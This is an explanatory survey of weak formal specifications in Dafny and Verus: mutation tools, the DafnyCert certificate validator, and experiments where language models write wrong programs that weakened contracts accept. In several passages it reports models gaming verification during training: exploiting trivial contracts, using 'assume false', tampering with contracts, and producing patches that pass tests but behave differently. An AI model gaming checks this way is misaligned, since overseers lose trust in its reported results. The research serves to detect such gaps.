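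In a new run on the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The new tasks were harder and required a different answer format, so the drop from the original run's 0.581 cannot be used to measure how much of the original result came from exploitation.

The filtered tasks also gave the model less to learn from. When all eight attempts at a task earn the same reward, none scores above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of verifying, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success. Weak specifications had made early training easier by supplying frequent rewards, some of them for the wrong behaviour.

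A third run used a larger model, let it revise its program up to three times after seeing the verifier's errors, and penalised attempts to change the contract or bypass the verifier. By the end, its programs passed verification on 31% of the held-out tasks. Because the run made all these changes at once, it gives little evidence about the effect of any one of them. Tan also points out that such checks detect when a model tampers with a contract, but not when the contract was too weak from the start.

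### How common is outright triviality?

`ensures true` and a bare `result >= 0` may not be typical weak specifications. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) provides some counts from a related setting, in which a model receives a Dafny program and writes its specification. The verifier can check only that the specification is true of the program, so the safest strategy is to claim as little as possible. Huang and colleagues, who train models on a similar task, explain that an empty specification that verifies can earn more reward than a serious attempt that fails, so they give no reward for `ensures true` or `requires false`.

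Yan and colleagues measured this effect by comparing each generated contract with a reference contract written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A generated contract passes their "subset" check if it allows every input that the reference allows and, on those inputs, accepts only outputs that the reference also accepts.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Contracts that verify | Contracts that also pass the subset check |
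|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| Reward for verifying | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| Additional reward for the subset check | 75.0% | 44.7% |

Rewarding verification alone greatly increased the number of contracts that verified but barely increased the number that were as strong as the reference. Some postconditions were trivially true, such as `"abc" == "abc"` and `500 <= 5000`. A filter that searched only for `ensures true` would miss these.

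Other contracts looked more reasonable. One program searches an n-by-n grid for a princess, marked with the letter p. The reference contract requires the returned position to be inside the grid and to contain a p. The model trained only to verify wrote a contract that requires each coordinate to be at least −1 and less than n. A program that always returns (0,0) satisfies that contract without reading the grid.

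With the additional reward, the model wrote a contract that Yan and colleagues describe as strictly stronger than the reference. It requires that the grid contain no princess if both coordinates are −1, and that the position contain her if neither is −1. But neither clause covers the case where only one coordinate is −1, so the contract as printed accepts a program that always returns (−1,0). The subset check should have rejected this contract, so the printed version may be incomplete. Either way, trying to satisfy the contract with a wrong program reveals a gap that readers could easily miss.

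Yan and colleagues then examined 115 failures from a model trained with the subset reward. They classified 60 as weak specifications, 51 as specifications that the verifier could not prove, and only 4 as trivial. Three of the trivial specifications were `ensures true`, and the fourth required a value to equal itself.

These figures suggest that trivial specifications are rare once training penalises them, and that a filter that catches only empty contracts would miss most weak ones. But the figures come from a sample of failures by a model that had already learned to avoid trivial specifications, so they don't show how often such specifications appear without that training.

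The category of weak specifications also includes cases in which the subset check failed for technical reasons, such as a parsing error. In the example that Yan and colleagues give, the generated contract for some weather data requires humidity and pressure to be non-negative. The reference contract requires every value to be at least −273.15, a limit that makes sense for a temperature in Celsius but not for humidity. The generated contract fails partly because it excludes negative humidity, even though excluding it is reasonable.

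A specification can be non-trivial in this classification and still accept a trivial program. The Cowbell Packing contract is non-trivial because it rules out negative results, but a program that just returns 0 satisfies it. Some of the 60 weak specifications may also accept trivial programs. The number is unknown because Yan and colleagues compared contracts with one another and did not try to write programs for them.

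### Judging a specification and breaking it

A model can also look for trivial specifications by reading them. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, used AlphaVerus's collection of Verus programs to test a tool that repairs proofs. Even after AlphaVerus's three checks, many of the programs had preconditions or postconditions that were always true, so success on them would be weak evidence that a repair tool works. Yang and colleagues therefore asked a language model whether each program's specification made it trivial to verify, repeating the question five times with slightly different wording and taking the majority vote. This left 67 programs. If they began with all 247 translations that Aggarwal and colleagues reported, the filter removed nearly three-quarters of them.

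A vote of this kind is easy to get, but it produces nothing that anyone else can check. A developer who doubts the verdict can only read the specification or ask another judge. A trivial program that verifies is better evidence, because the developer can rerun the verifier on it.

The vote can also reject a sound contract. If the trivial clause `ensures 500 <= 5000` is added to the full sorting contract, the contract still accepts only programs that sort. A judge looking for empty clauses might reject it, even though no attacker could satisfy it with a wrong program.

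An attacker's weakness is different because it must write code that the verifier accepts. Llama had seen very little Verus, so all 32 of its attempts could fail because of syntax errors even if the contract permitted any output. This may be how specifications with empty postconditions survived AlphaVerus's exploit model. A judge writes no code, so it can flag a suspicious contract that a weak attacker fails to break. Developers could use a judge to choose which contracts to attack for longer, then use the attack to confirm that those contracts are flawed.

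The strength of the attacker can change the result considerably, as *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found for tasks that use tests instead of formal contracts. The audit covered 49 bug-fixing tasks from real software. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix on 22.4% of the tasks. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%, averaged over three runs. These are not error rates, because different behaviour is not always wrong. But the increase suggests that tasks screened with one model may still contain gaps that a stronger model would find during training.

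## DafnyCert: mutated programs as checkable evidence

A language model that writes Verus poorly may fail to produce a wrong program that satisfies even an empty contract. A mutation tool avoids this problem by starting from a verified program and changing part of it. But many of the changed programs behave exactly like the original, so somebody has to sort through the ones that pass verification. DafnyCert, which Silva and colleagues published in November 2026, automates this sorting. For each specification, it searches for a certificate, a file that anyone can recheck with Dafny. The certificate shows either that the specification is determinate, meaning it allows exactly one output for each valid input, or that it is underdetermined.

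### MutDafny and the problem of equivalent mutants

DafnyCert gets its altered programs from an earlier tool, MutDafny (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025), which has 40 mutation operators, or rules for changing a Dafny program. An operator might replace `<` with `<=`, delete a statement or swap two arguments. Amaral, Mendes and Campos adapted 30 of the operators from mutation tools for other languages. They derived the other ten by reading 1,475 commits that seemed to fix bugs in public Dafny projects and reversing the fixes, so that each of these operators introduces a mistake that programmers really make.

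One of their examples is a method that should return the elements that two arrays have in common. Its contract requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays, but it doesn't require every shared element to occur in the result. The method adds elements to its result inside an `if` block. If MutDafny deletes that block, the method always returns an empty list and still verifies. For the arrays [1,2] and [2,3], it returns [] instead of [2].

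Amaral and colleagues ran the tool on 794 programs, most of them from DafnyBench. Of the 118,458 mutants, 30,459 verified, including 11,035 in methods that had a postcondition. One person spent eight hours examining 284 of those 11,035, all from 24 randomly chosen files. Of the 284, 77 exposed a total of five weak specifications, 157 were equivalent mutants, and 50 were unclear. At that pace, examining all 11,035 would take about 310 hours.

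An equivalent mutant is a changed program that behaves like the original on every input. Suppose a loop counts `i` up from 0 in steps of one and continues while `i < |a|`. Changing the condition to `i != |a|` makes no difference, because `i` always reaches exactly `|a|`, the length of the list. A mutant like this passes even a perfect specification, so its survival is not evidence that the specification is weak. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general.

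*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants in real projects are equivalent. In the hand-checked Dafny sample, 55% were equivalent, but that sample contained only mutants that had passed the verifier, which had already removed most of those that behaved differently. Shu and colleagues also found that language models detect equivalent mutants more accurately overall than ten older techniques. But a model's prediction can still be wrong, and it provides no evidence that a developer can recheck.

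It is safer to require an input on which the mutant and the original produce different results. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that does this for ordinary software tests. Engineers review only tests that distinguish a mutant from the original program, so they never have to review an equivalent mutant, though the system may waste computing time on one. DafnyCert also requires such an input when it tests specifications.

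### Calling the method twice

Before it mutates anything, DafnyCert tries to prove that the specification is determinate. It writes a small extra method, called a harness, which calls the original method twice on equal inputs and promises that the two outputs are equal. For a method `M` with precondition `P` and a single integer as input and output, the harness looks roughly like this:

```
method Check(x1: int, x2: int) returns (y1: int, y2: int)
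  requires P(x1) && P(x2) && x1 == x2
  ensures  y1 == y2
{
  y1 := M(x1);
  y2 := M(x2);
}
```

This may look trivial, since a deterministic program obviously gives the same answer twice. But Dafny uses only the contract of `M`, as it did with `Find`, so all it knows about `y1` and `y2` is that each satisfies the postcondition. The proof can therefore succeed only if the following statement is true for all x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂:

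P(x₁) ∧ P(x₂) ∧ x₁ = x₂ ∧ Q(x₁,y₁) ∧ Q(x₂,y₂) ⟹ y₁ = y₂

The statement is false for the sorting contract that required only a sorted list of the right length. With [3,1,2] as both inputs, y₁ could be [1,1,1] and y₂ could be [3,3,3]. The statement is true once the contract also requires the same elements as the input, though proving it for lists of every length requires induction.

The harness uses two copies of the input because a method may modify an array it receives. Separate copies prevent the first call from changing the second call's input. The harness then compares the modified arrays as well as the returned values.

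A successful proof shows that the contract allows at most one output for each valid input. The contract also allows at least one, the original program's output, because that program verifies. The contract could still be vacuous, so DafnyCert adds `assert false` to the end of the harness as a smoke test and rejects the certificate if Dafny can prove it. Dafny may fail to find a contradiction, so a certificate of determinacy still depends on the assumption that some valid input exists.

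Dafny sometimes cannot prove a true statement without extra lines of proof. The method `addPairwise` adds neighbouring elements of a list, so [1,5,7] becomes [6,12]. Its contract fixes the length of the result and the value of each element, so only one list is possible. Dafny proved that the two outputs agreed element by element but not that the lists were equal. With a few extra lines of proof, which have no effect when the program runs, it proved this too.

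### The VeriEquivBench check

The idea for the harness came from Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, a benchmark of 2,389 programming problems with verified Dafny code. Their check calls the method only once and compares the result with an arbitrary value that is assumed only to satisfy the contract. For example, they consider a method `Max` that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but whose contract requires only that the result be at least a. For the inputs 2 and 7, the method returns 7 but the arbitrary value could be 3, so Dafny cannot prove them equal and the contract fails the check.

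Using one call and an arbitrary value is logically equivalent to using two calls, but an arbitrary array lacks facts that Dafny automatically has about an array returned by a method, such as whether it already existed when the next call began. The older check therefore fails on a determinate contract for squaring every element of an array. Of the 587 determinate specifications in the DafnyCert study, the older check proved 453 and DafnyCert's harness proved 515.

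Zeng and colleagues applied their check to three earlier collections of Dafny programs. It succeeded on 76.22% of Dafny-Synthesis, 61.29% of CloverBench and 43.09% of DafnyBench. A determinate specification can fail the check, so these percentages are better read as minimums for the share of specifications that are determinate. Still, the programs that AlphaVerus translated into Verus came from DafnyBench, so even a faithful translation could have inherited a contract that allowed several outputs.

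### From a ladder to a witness

If the proof fails, DafnyCert looks for a second program that satisfies the contract but behaves differently. Silva and colleagues illustrate the search with `AddMinimumRungs`, a method from VeriEquivBench. It takes the heights of the rungs on a ladder and the greatest distance a person can climb in one step. It should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the person can get from the floor to the top. If the only rung is at height 3 and the person can climb 1 unit at a time, the answer is 2, because the ladder needs new rungs at heights 1 and 2.

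The precondition requires at least one rung, a distance of at least 1, and heights that are positive and strictly increasing. The postcondition is just `result >= 0`. The harness cannot verify, because 0 and 1 are both acceptable results for any ladder. DafnyCert then proceeds as follows:

1. It translates the method into Python and uses Hypothesis, a library that generates random test inputs, to collect up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition. It runs the original method on them and records the outputs.
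2. MutDafny produces mutants, and Dafny checks each one against the unchanged contract. One mutant replaces the whole body with `result := 0`, which verifies.
3. DafnyCert runs the surviving mutants on the recorded inputs. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum distance of 1, the original returns (463 − 1)/1 = 462. The mutant returns 0.
4. It writes both programs and the input into a certificate. Dafny verifies the two programs and runs them, and once it has confirmed the difference the search stops.

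This proves that the contract is underdetermined. It is also weak, because each ladder has only one right answer, and a person who can climb one unit at a time cannot reach a rung at height 463 without help.

The argument works only for deterministic methods. A randomised program can return different outputs for the same input, so different outputs from two runs would not show that two programs differ. Silva and colleagues therefore exclude randomised algorithms.

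Finding valid inputs can be as difficult as finding a suitable mutant. If Hypothesis generated five different heights at random, they would be in increasing order about once in 120 attempts. DafnyCert recognises common kinds of precondition and builds inputs to fit them. For the ladder, it can generate distinct positive numbers and sort them. This increased the share of methods with at least one valid input from 87.8% to 96.4%.

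### Deleting the whole body

Most of MutDafny's operators make small local changes, which can fail to expose a very loose contract. To find out what the tool was missing, two members of the DafnyCert team examined methods for which none of its mutants had verified. They designed nine more operators, including ones that change an element of a list, swap two elements or add 1 to a number. The crudest operator discards the method's body and assigns a default value to each output, as in the ladder example.

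Software testers had already used this trick to evaluate test suites. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) describes removing all the logic from a method, returning a fixed value instead, and checking whether any test fails. Such a drastic change is less likely than a small one to produce an equivalent mutant. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 open-source projects. In the study's median project, 10.1% of the mutated methods could lose all their logic without any test failing.

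Silva and colleagues compared the operators on a random sample of 491 VeriEquivBench methods. Running every operator produced 112,734 mutants and witnesses for 404 methods. They then calculated which combination of operators would reach a given share of those 404 methods with the fewest mutants.

| Operators used | Share of all mutants | Share of the 404 methods with a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-body replacement alone | 0.6% | 73.3% |
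| Whole-body replacement and one MutDafny operator | 1.4% | 90.1% |
| 8 operators | 4.5% | 95.0% |
| 9 operators | 11.8% | 99.0% |
| 12 operators | 22.7% | 100% |

Replacing the whole body with default outputs was therefore enough for 296 of these methods (73.3%) and required only about 700 mutants. This means that 60% of the 491 contracts in the sample accepted a program that ignores its input and gives a different answer from the original. Someone who wants to test a specification without installing any of these tools could start by replacing the body with a constant and running the verifier again.

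The proportion would probably be lower for specifications that experts wrote for real systems. Language models wrote the specifications in VeriEquivBench, and Zeng and colleagues describe most of the verified ones as incomplete. The IronFleet patch, by contrast, needed matching changes in the code and the protocol, so a constant would not have been enough.

DafnyCert uses the set of 12 operators. With the normal time limit of 300 seconds per method, this set found witnesses for 402 methods in the sample, while the full set found 381. The full set could in principle find everything the smaller one does, but it ran out of time on 96 methods, compared with 17 for the smaller set. It also took more than twice as long. The 12 operators did almost as well on the rest of VeriEquivBench, which was not used to choose them, producing witnesses for 91.6% of its 2,841 underdetermined specifications.

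### Why the validator can accept certificates from anyone

A program that searches for certificates may have bugs, and a language model doing the search may cheat, as some did by using `assume false`. DafnyCert therefore uses a separate validator to decide whether to accept each certificate, applying the same checks regardless of what produced it.

A certificate is a fixed template with a few marked regions for the producer to fill in. For the ladder, the producer supplies only the new body, `result := 0`, and the input. The validator generates a fresh template from the original benchmark file and rejects the certificate if any byte outside the marked regions differs. This check catches a producer who weakens the contract, alters the original method or changes the final comparison.

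The validator next searches the marked regions for constructs that bypass verification, including `assume`, `{:verify false}` and lemmas without proofs. If the certificate is meant to show that a specification is underdetermined, the validator also checks that both programs receive the same input. Dafny must then verify both programs, and running them must confirm that the input satisfies the precondition and that the outputs differ. For a certificate of determinacy, Dafny must verify the harness and fail to prove the added `assert false`.

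A bug in the search can thus make DafnyCert miss a certificate but not make the validator accept a false one. Users still have to trust the validator and Dafny. Nezamabadi (2025) notes in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that both have had bugs that undermine their guarantees. The paper presents replacements for both that are proved correct and cover part of the language, including loops, arrays and recursive methods.

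A certificate that a specification is underdetermined depends less on Dafny than a certificate of determinacy does. For the ladder method, a reader can check by hand that [463] and 1 are valid inputs and that the outputs 462 and 0 are both at least 0. This shows that the contract allows two outputs, even if Dafny made a mistake about how the programs behave on other inputs. A certificate of determinacy can't be checked this way because it makes a claim about every valid input.

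### Results on 3,910 methods

Silva and colleagues tested DafnyCert on 3,692 methods from VeriEquivBench and 218 from Dafny-Synthesis, a collection of simpler tasks with verified programs written by language models. DafnyCert automatically certified 3,570 of the 3,910 methods (91.3%). The team later obtained certificates for the rest by other means and could then count what the automatic search had missed.

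| Specification | Methods | Certified automatically | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinate | 587 | 515 (87.7%) | 2.6 seconds |
| Underdetermined | 3,323 | 3,055 (91.9%) | 35.0 seconds |

The whole run took 58 hours of processing, or about 4.8 hours with 12 methods running at a time. Verifying mutants took most of that time. The 340 methods that DafnyCert failed to certify used 15.6 hours, more than a quarter of the total.

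Most of the failures were on underdetermined specifications, for these reasons:

| What went wrong | Methods |
|---|---|
| The input generator failed | 9 |
| MutDafny produced no mutants | 7 |
| The search found no valid inputs | 107 |
| No difference on fewer than 50 valid inputs | 49 |
| No difference on 50 or more valid inputs | 96 |
| Total | 268 |

In 165 of these 268 cases, DafnyCert had few or no valid inputs, so a better input generator might help more than additional mutation operators. For the 96 methods with plenty of inputs, the surviving mutants may all have been equivalent to the original, or the inputs may have missed the cases where a mutant behaved differently. Silva and colleagues suggest generating inputs that target the branches a mutation affects, and building mutants around output values that the contract allows.

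The other 72 failures involved determinate specifications for which Dafny could not complete the proof. It usually stopped within seconds, so more time would probably not have helped. The proofs that eventually worked needed a median of 32 extra lines, and 59 of them used a recursive lemma, which is how Dafny programmers write an argument by induction.

All of these methods come from benchmarks, and they are self-contained and take few inputs. Industrial Dafny code tends to modify more shared memory and span more modules, so the team expects certificates for it to be harder to produce. They also had to leave out 2,880 benchmark methods, 2,612 of them because the original program did not verify.

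### An agent for the leftovers

To complete the dataset, the team solved four of the 340 remaining methods by hand. They put these solutions, three small examples and some general strategies into a prompt for the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5. The agent could run the validator and revise rejected certificates.

It produced an accepted certificate for each of the 336 methods. The validator accepted 279 of them on the first attempt, and none needed more than ten attempts. The work took about 6.8 hours and cost $90.09, or $0.27 per method.

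The agent had to find witnesses that mutation had missed as well as write inductive proofs, and it never failed at either task, so mutation seems to have mainly saved money on this benchmark. Silva and colleagues estimate that using the agent for all 3,910 methods would have cost about $1,048 and taken 79 hours. They did not need to trust the agent's judgement on either task, because the validator checked its certificates like any others.

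### Mutation scores and proof coverage

When DafnyCert finds no certificate, it falls back on the mutation score, the percentage of mutants that fail to verify. It predicts that a specification is determinate only if every mutant failed. On the 324 uncertified methods that had a score, this prediction was hardly better than chance. Of the 72 determinate specifications in that group, 61 had at least one surviving mutant, which must have been equivalent to the original. Another 21 specifications were underdetermined but rejected every mutant the tool tried. A threshold of 83% would have separated the two groups much better, but the team could find it only because they already knew which specifications were determinate.

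Proof coverage uses no mutants and builds on the method that Tomb and Joshi used to detect contradictory assumptions. To prove a claim, Dafny's solver shows that the known facts contradict the claim's negation. It can then report an unsatisfiable core, a subset of those facts that is enough to produce the contradiction. If the core doesn't include a line of the program, the proof did not need that line, and the contract may not constrain it.

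*ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) extends this method and displays the results in a code editor. It separates lines that help prove the postcondition, lines that matter only for other checks, such as array bounds, and lines that no proof uses. It classifies a postcondition as strong if every line of the body helps prove it. Solvers sometimes include unnecessary facts in a core, so the tool can remove facts one by one to see whether the contradiction remains.

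A contract can be very loose even when its proof depends on every line of the program. The earlier method that returns the length of a list under the contract `n <= |a|` is an example. The proof depends on its only line, `n := |a|`, because replacing it with `n := |a| + 1` would violate the contract. Coverage is therefore complete, yet `n := 0` also verifies. Complete coverage shows that *some* change to each line would break the proof, but a determinate specification has to reject *every* change that alters the output.

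Silva, Martins and Mendes evaluated ProofPulse against human labels for the Dafny-Synthesis programs. ProofPulse classified 205 postconditions as strong, and people had labelled 184 of those strong, a precision of 90%. It never flagged as weak a postcondition that people had labelled strong. But most of the postconditions were strong, and ProofPulse detected only 13 of the 34 that people had labelled weak.

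The DafnyCert study compared all three tools using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every classification is right, about 0 if the tool does no better than chance, and −1 if every classification is wrong. The coefficients below count a missing answer as an error.

| Tool | Determinate, classified correctly (of 587) | Underdetermined, classified correctly (of 3,323) | Correlation | Hours of processing |
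|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyCert | 526 | 3,286 | 0.90 | 58.0 |
| VeriEquivBench check | 453 | 3,087 | 0.66 | 2.1 |
| ProofPulse | 412 | 2,873 | 0.49 | 4.2 |

DafnyCert has an advantage here because the accepted certificates define the right answers. It cannot be wrong about any method it certified, so its score mainly reflects how many methods it certified. The dataset also includes only methods that its certificates can handle.

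The VeriEquivBench check comes much closer, with 0.88 against 0.92, if the comparison includes only methods that all three tools classified. The check cannot prove that a specification is underdetermined, so the study counted every failed proof as "underdetermined". That assumption was usually right because 85% of the specifications were underdetermined. It would be wrong more often for carefully written contracts, where a failed proof is more likely to mean that Dafny needed a lemma.

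### "Strong" specifications that allow several outputs

VeriEquivBench labels whole files "strong" or "weak", while certificates apply to individual methods. To compare the two fairly, Silva and colleagues looked at the 1,534 files that contained only one method. Of the 359 specifications labelled strong, 252 (70.2%) were underdetermined. `AddMinimumRungs` was labelled strong. The human-assigned labels in Dafny-Synthesis were more reliable, though the certificates contradicted some of those too.

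How Zeng and colleagues produced the labels explains much of the disagreement. They first had Claude turn each problem description into a complete formal specification, which did not have to verify, and labeled it "strong". They then gave Claude that specification, the description and a working Python solution, asked for Dafny code that did verify, and labeled the specification in that code "weak". The labels therefore record which step produced a specification, and nobody had confirmed that each specification was as strong or as weak as its label suggested. By their own count, only 7.14% of the strong versions for problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, qualified as rigorously verified, complete specifications.

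The 70.2% probably overstates the problem for the strong specifications as a whole. DafnyCert can only study programs that verify, and it is harder to verify a program against a demanding specification than a loose one. The 359 specifications that passed are therefore likely to be looser than those that did not. Some of the 252 may also not be mistakes, because some programming problems accept more than one answer.

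The labels were also wrong in the opposite direction, as 88 of the 1,175 specifications labelled weak were determinate. Two of the researchers independently compared ten of these with the problem descriptions and agreed that all ten were correct. In four cases, the "weak" specification had the same postconditions as its "strong" counterpart. In five others, the "strong" specification had no postcondition at all.

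## Language models attacking weakened Verus contracts

Measuring how good an attacker is requires contracts with known gaps, and the labels in VeriEquivBench were too unreliable for this. In October 2026, Agrawal reported an experiment that began with 12 expert-checked contracts. Agrawal removed one requirement from each and asked language models to write a wrong program that the weakened contract would accept. The experiment mainly tested whether attackers do better when they can see the results of their earlier attempts. On these tasks, attackers that could see them did much worse than those that could not.

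The tasks come from *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with an English description, a Verus contract, a working Rust program and a proof. At least two experts reviewed each problem. The team also converted most of the postconditions into programs and ran them on deliberately wrong outputs. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, which they sent back for correction.

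### The first year with four different digits

One of the 12 tasks, *Beautiful Year*, gives a year y between 1000 and 9000 and asks for the next year whose digits are all different. For 1987, the answer is 2013. A complete contract must require that the result is later than y, that its digits are all different, and that no year between y and the result has four different digits. Agrawal removed the last requirement.

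A program that always returns 9876 then satisfies the contract. The year 9876 has four different digits and is later than every valid input, because no input exceeds 9000. But it is the wrong answer for 1987 and almost every other year.

### What counts as a witness

Agrawal counts a program as a certified witness only if it meets four conditions:

1. It compiles as ordinary Rust.
2. It verifies under the weakened contract.
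3. It fails to verify once the missing requirement is back in the contract.
4. It gives the wrong output in at least one official test case.

A program has to compile so that someone can run it and see what it returns. This is an obstacle in Verus because some types, such as unbounded integers, exist only in specifications and proofs. Xie and colleagues found that models often copy these types into executable code, where they cause errors. The program also has to verify under the weakened contract, because a program that the contract rejects doesn't reveal a gap in it.

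The witness's failure under the restored contract links it to the missing requirement, since a program that passed there too would either be correct or exploit some other gap. But a failed proof doesn't show that a program is wrong, because Verus sometimes needs extra proof steps to accept a correct one. The test case confirms the error by showing that the program gives a wrong output. In a worked example in *SWE-Proof*, tests revealed that one of 20 candidate attacks was a legitimate alternative solution.

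The test case would not be enough by itself either. Some problems have several right answers, and a test may list only one, so a correct program could fail the test and still satisfy a good contract.

The program that returns 9876 meets all four conditions. It compiles, verifies under the weakened contract, fails under the full one, and returns 9876 instead of 2013 for the input 1987. By contrast, a DafnyCert certificate of weakness doesn't show that either program is wrong.

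Agrawal also held out two test cases per task from certification. Of the 85 witnesses from the most successful search method, 79 gave a wrong output on at least one of the held-out cases. The other six are still wrong, because they had already failed an official case, but they may be wrong on fewer inputs.

### Four ways to use three calls

The attackers were Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each model attacked each of the 12 tasks three times with each search method, for 144 runs per method. A run consisted of three calls to the model and succeeded if any of the three candidates was a certified witness.

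The first call was the same for every method. The prompt contained the English description, the weakened contract, eight examples of wrong behaviour, and a statement that the contract had been deliberately weakened. The model had to write a program that would verify but violate the task, using a single Rust expression without loops or statements.

The methods differed in what the model received in its second and third calls:

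| Method | Second and third calls | Successful runs (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | the original prompt again | 85 (59.0%) |
| Blank feedback | the previous candidate, with every result marked "not evaluated" | 71 (49.3%) |
| Real feedback | the previous candidate, with results from the compiler, the verifier and the tests | 39 (27.1%) |
| Self-assessment | the previous candidate, with a request to judge it and then revise it | 34 (23.6%) |

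Each method used 432 calls, so independent attempts averaged about 5 calls per successful run and real feedback about 11. Independent attempts did better than real feedback with all four models and on 11 of the 12 tasks.

### How feedback can destroy the evidence

Another task asks whether a watermelon weighing w kilos can be divided into two parts that each weigh an even number of kilos. The answer is yes for every even w above 2. With the relation between input and output removed from the contract, one successful attack was the expression `w >= 6`, which wrongly returns false for a weight of 4, even though 4 can be divided into 2 and 2.

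Suppose a model in a feedback loop has written this expression, and its next prompt includes a table of test results showing that the answer for 4 should have been yes. The model could easily write `w > 2 && w % 2 == 0`, which passes every test and satisfies the full contract. A developer who saw only this final version would not learn about the gap.

Agrawal did not ask for such a correction. The prompt repeated that the aim was to violate the task and suggested preserving the failure if a candidate verified but failed the tests. A list of failed tests may still push a model towards the right answer, since models usually use such lists to correct their code.

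The blank-feedback method helps to explain why real feedback led to fewer successes than independent attempts. With real feedback, the model sees its previous candidate and that candidate's results. With independent attempts, it sees neither. With blank feedback, it sees the candidate but not the results, in a prompt of almost the same length as with real feedback. Withholding the results raised the success rate by 22.2 percentage points, from 27.1% to 49.3%, and withholding the previous candidate as well added another 9.7 points. Showing the model the results therefore accounted for about 70% of the gap between real feedback and independent attempts.

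However, these figures do not show that feedback turned witnesses into correct programs, because a run counted as a success if any of its three candidates qualified. A witness from the first call still counted even if the model corrected it later. With independent attempts, the first call alone succeeded in 38 runs. The feedback loop started from the same prompt, so its first calls probably succeeded about as often, yet its final total was only 39. Its two later calls therefore seem to have added almost nothing, while two more independent calls added 47 successes.

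The loss must therefore have come mainly from runs that had not yet succeeded. In *Beautiful Year*, for example, a model might first try `y + 1`. For 1987 this gives 1988, which repeats a digit and so violates even the weakened contract. The model needs a different wrong program, such as one that returns 9876, but the test table shows that the right answer is 2013. The model might then try to compute the right answer instead of attacking the contract. This explanation is plausible, but Agrawal does not report how often candidates changed from wrong to right.

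Badly formatted answers explain only a little of the gap. When Agrawal repaired them automatically before certification, independent attempts still led by 27.1 points, down from 31.9. The poor result for self-assessment is harder to explain, because those models received no tool results. Asking a model to judge its own candidate may have had a similar effect to showing it tests that had failed, or the longer answer format may have led to more unusable candidates.

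Feedback from the same verifier helps when the goal is a correct proof. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 correct programs with their contracts and asked it to supply the proofs. On a sample of 200 problems, it succeeded on 20.5% with ten independent attempts, and on 48.5% when it could revise its proof up to ten times after seeing Verus's error messages. A repair loop that works well for writing verified code may therefore not work well for attacking contracts.

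Some models also gain little from revising their work, whatever the goal. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B did no better with repair than with the same number of fresh attempts, though Gemini 3 Flash kept improving in Dafny and Verus over 15 rounds. Three of Agrawal's four attackers are open models, so this weakness may explain some of the 9.7-point gap between blank feedback and independent attempts. It doesn't explain why real results were so much worse than blank ones.

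### One attempt or three

A single independent attempt succeeded in 26.4% of runs and three attempts succeeded in 59.0%. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)³ = 1 − 0.736³ ≈ 60.1%.

The observed figure is close to this, so the second and third attempts were worth nearly as much as the first.

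The formula will overestimate the benefit of many more attempts, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all cases have a 50% chance of success per attempt and the rest are impossible. The average chance is 25%, so the formula predicts 58% success after three attempts. The true figure is 44%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. In the experiment, success after three attempts ranged from 2 of 12 runs on one task to 11 of 12 on another, so the formula's prediction of 95% after ten attempts is probably too high.

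Agrawal repeated the 144 runs with the same prompt and no feedback, and 85 again succeeded. Both sets found a witness in 74 cases, but it was the same expression in only 31 of them. Each set found a witness in 11 of the 59 cases where the other failed, so a failed search of this size is weak evidence that no witness exists.

### When a constant is enough

In seven of the 12 tasks, including the watermelon task, Agrawal removed the whole relation between input and output. Another of the seven is to decide whether the number of 4s and 7s in a given number is made up only of 4s and 7s. A program that always returns `true` satisfies the weakened contract, and an attacker needs no insight to find it. The contracts for the other five tasks, such as *Beautiful Year*, still constrained the output meaningfully.

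| Remaining contract | Independent attempts | Real feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relation between input and output (7 tasks) | 50 of 84 (59.5%) | 27 of 84 (32.1%) | 27.4 points |
| A meaningful constraint (5 tasks) | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 38.3 points |

Feedback reduced success even more on the five tasks with a meaningful constraint, so the main result does not depend on trivial contracts.

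Oddly, though, independent attempts did no better on the seven easier tasks. About 40% of those runs failed, even though the models had three chances to write something like `true` or `0`. On one of these tasks, which asks how many dominoes fit on a board, independent attempts succeeded in only 2 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for real feedback. This was the only task where feedback did better. Many of these failures probably came from difficulty writing an expression that Rust and Verus accept rather than difficulty finding a gap.

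Simple attacks also worked on some of the five tasks with a remaining constraint. A program that always returns 9876 passes for *Beautiful Year*. A second task is to find the height of the tallest pyramid one can build from n cubes. Once the contract no longer requires the tallest one, a program that always returns 0 passes. A third task is to count the places a person could occupy in a queue of n people, and a model wrote a program that returns n. For a queue of three in which the person has at least one of them in front and at most one behind, the right answer is 2, but this program returns 3.

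### Repairing the contract

Agrawal also tested whether witnesses help to repair a contract, using the original 12 tasks and four more. A model received the English description, the weakened contract, a witness, and a test case that the witness failed. The model had to make a small addition to the contract so that it rejected the witness and similar wrong programs but still accepted correct ones.

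The words "and similar" matter because adding `result != 9876` to the contract for *Beautiful Year* would reject the witness but still accept a program that always returns 9875. Requiring that no earlier year qualifies would reject both.

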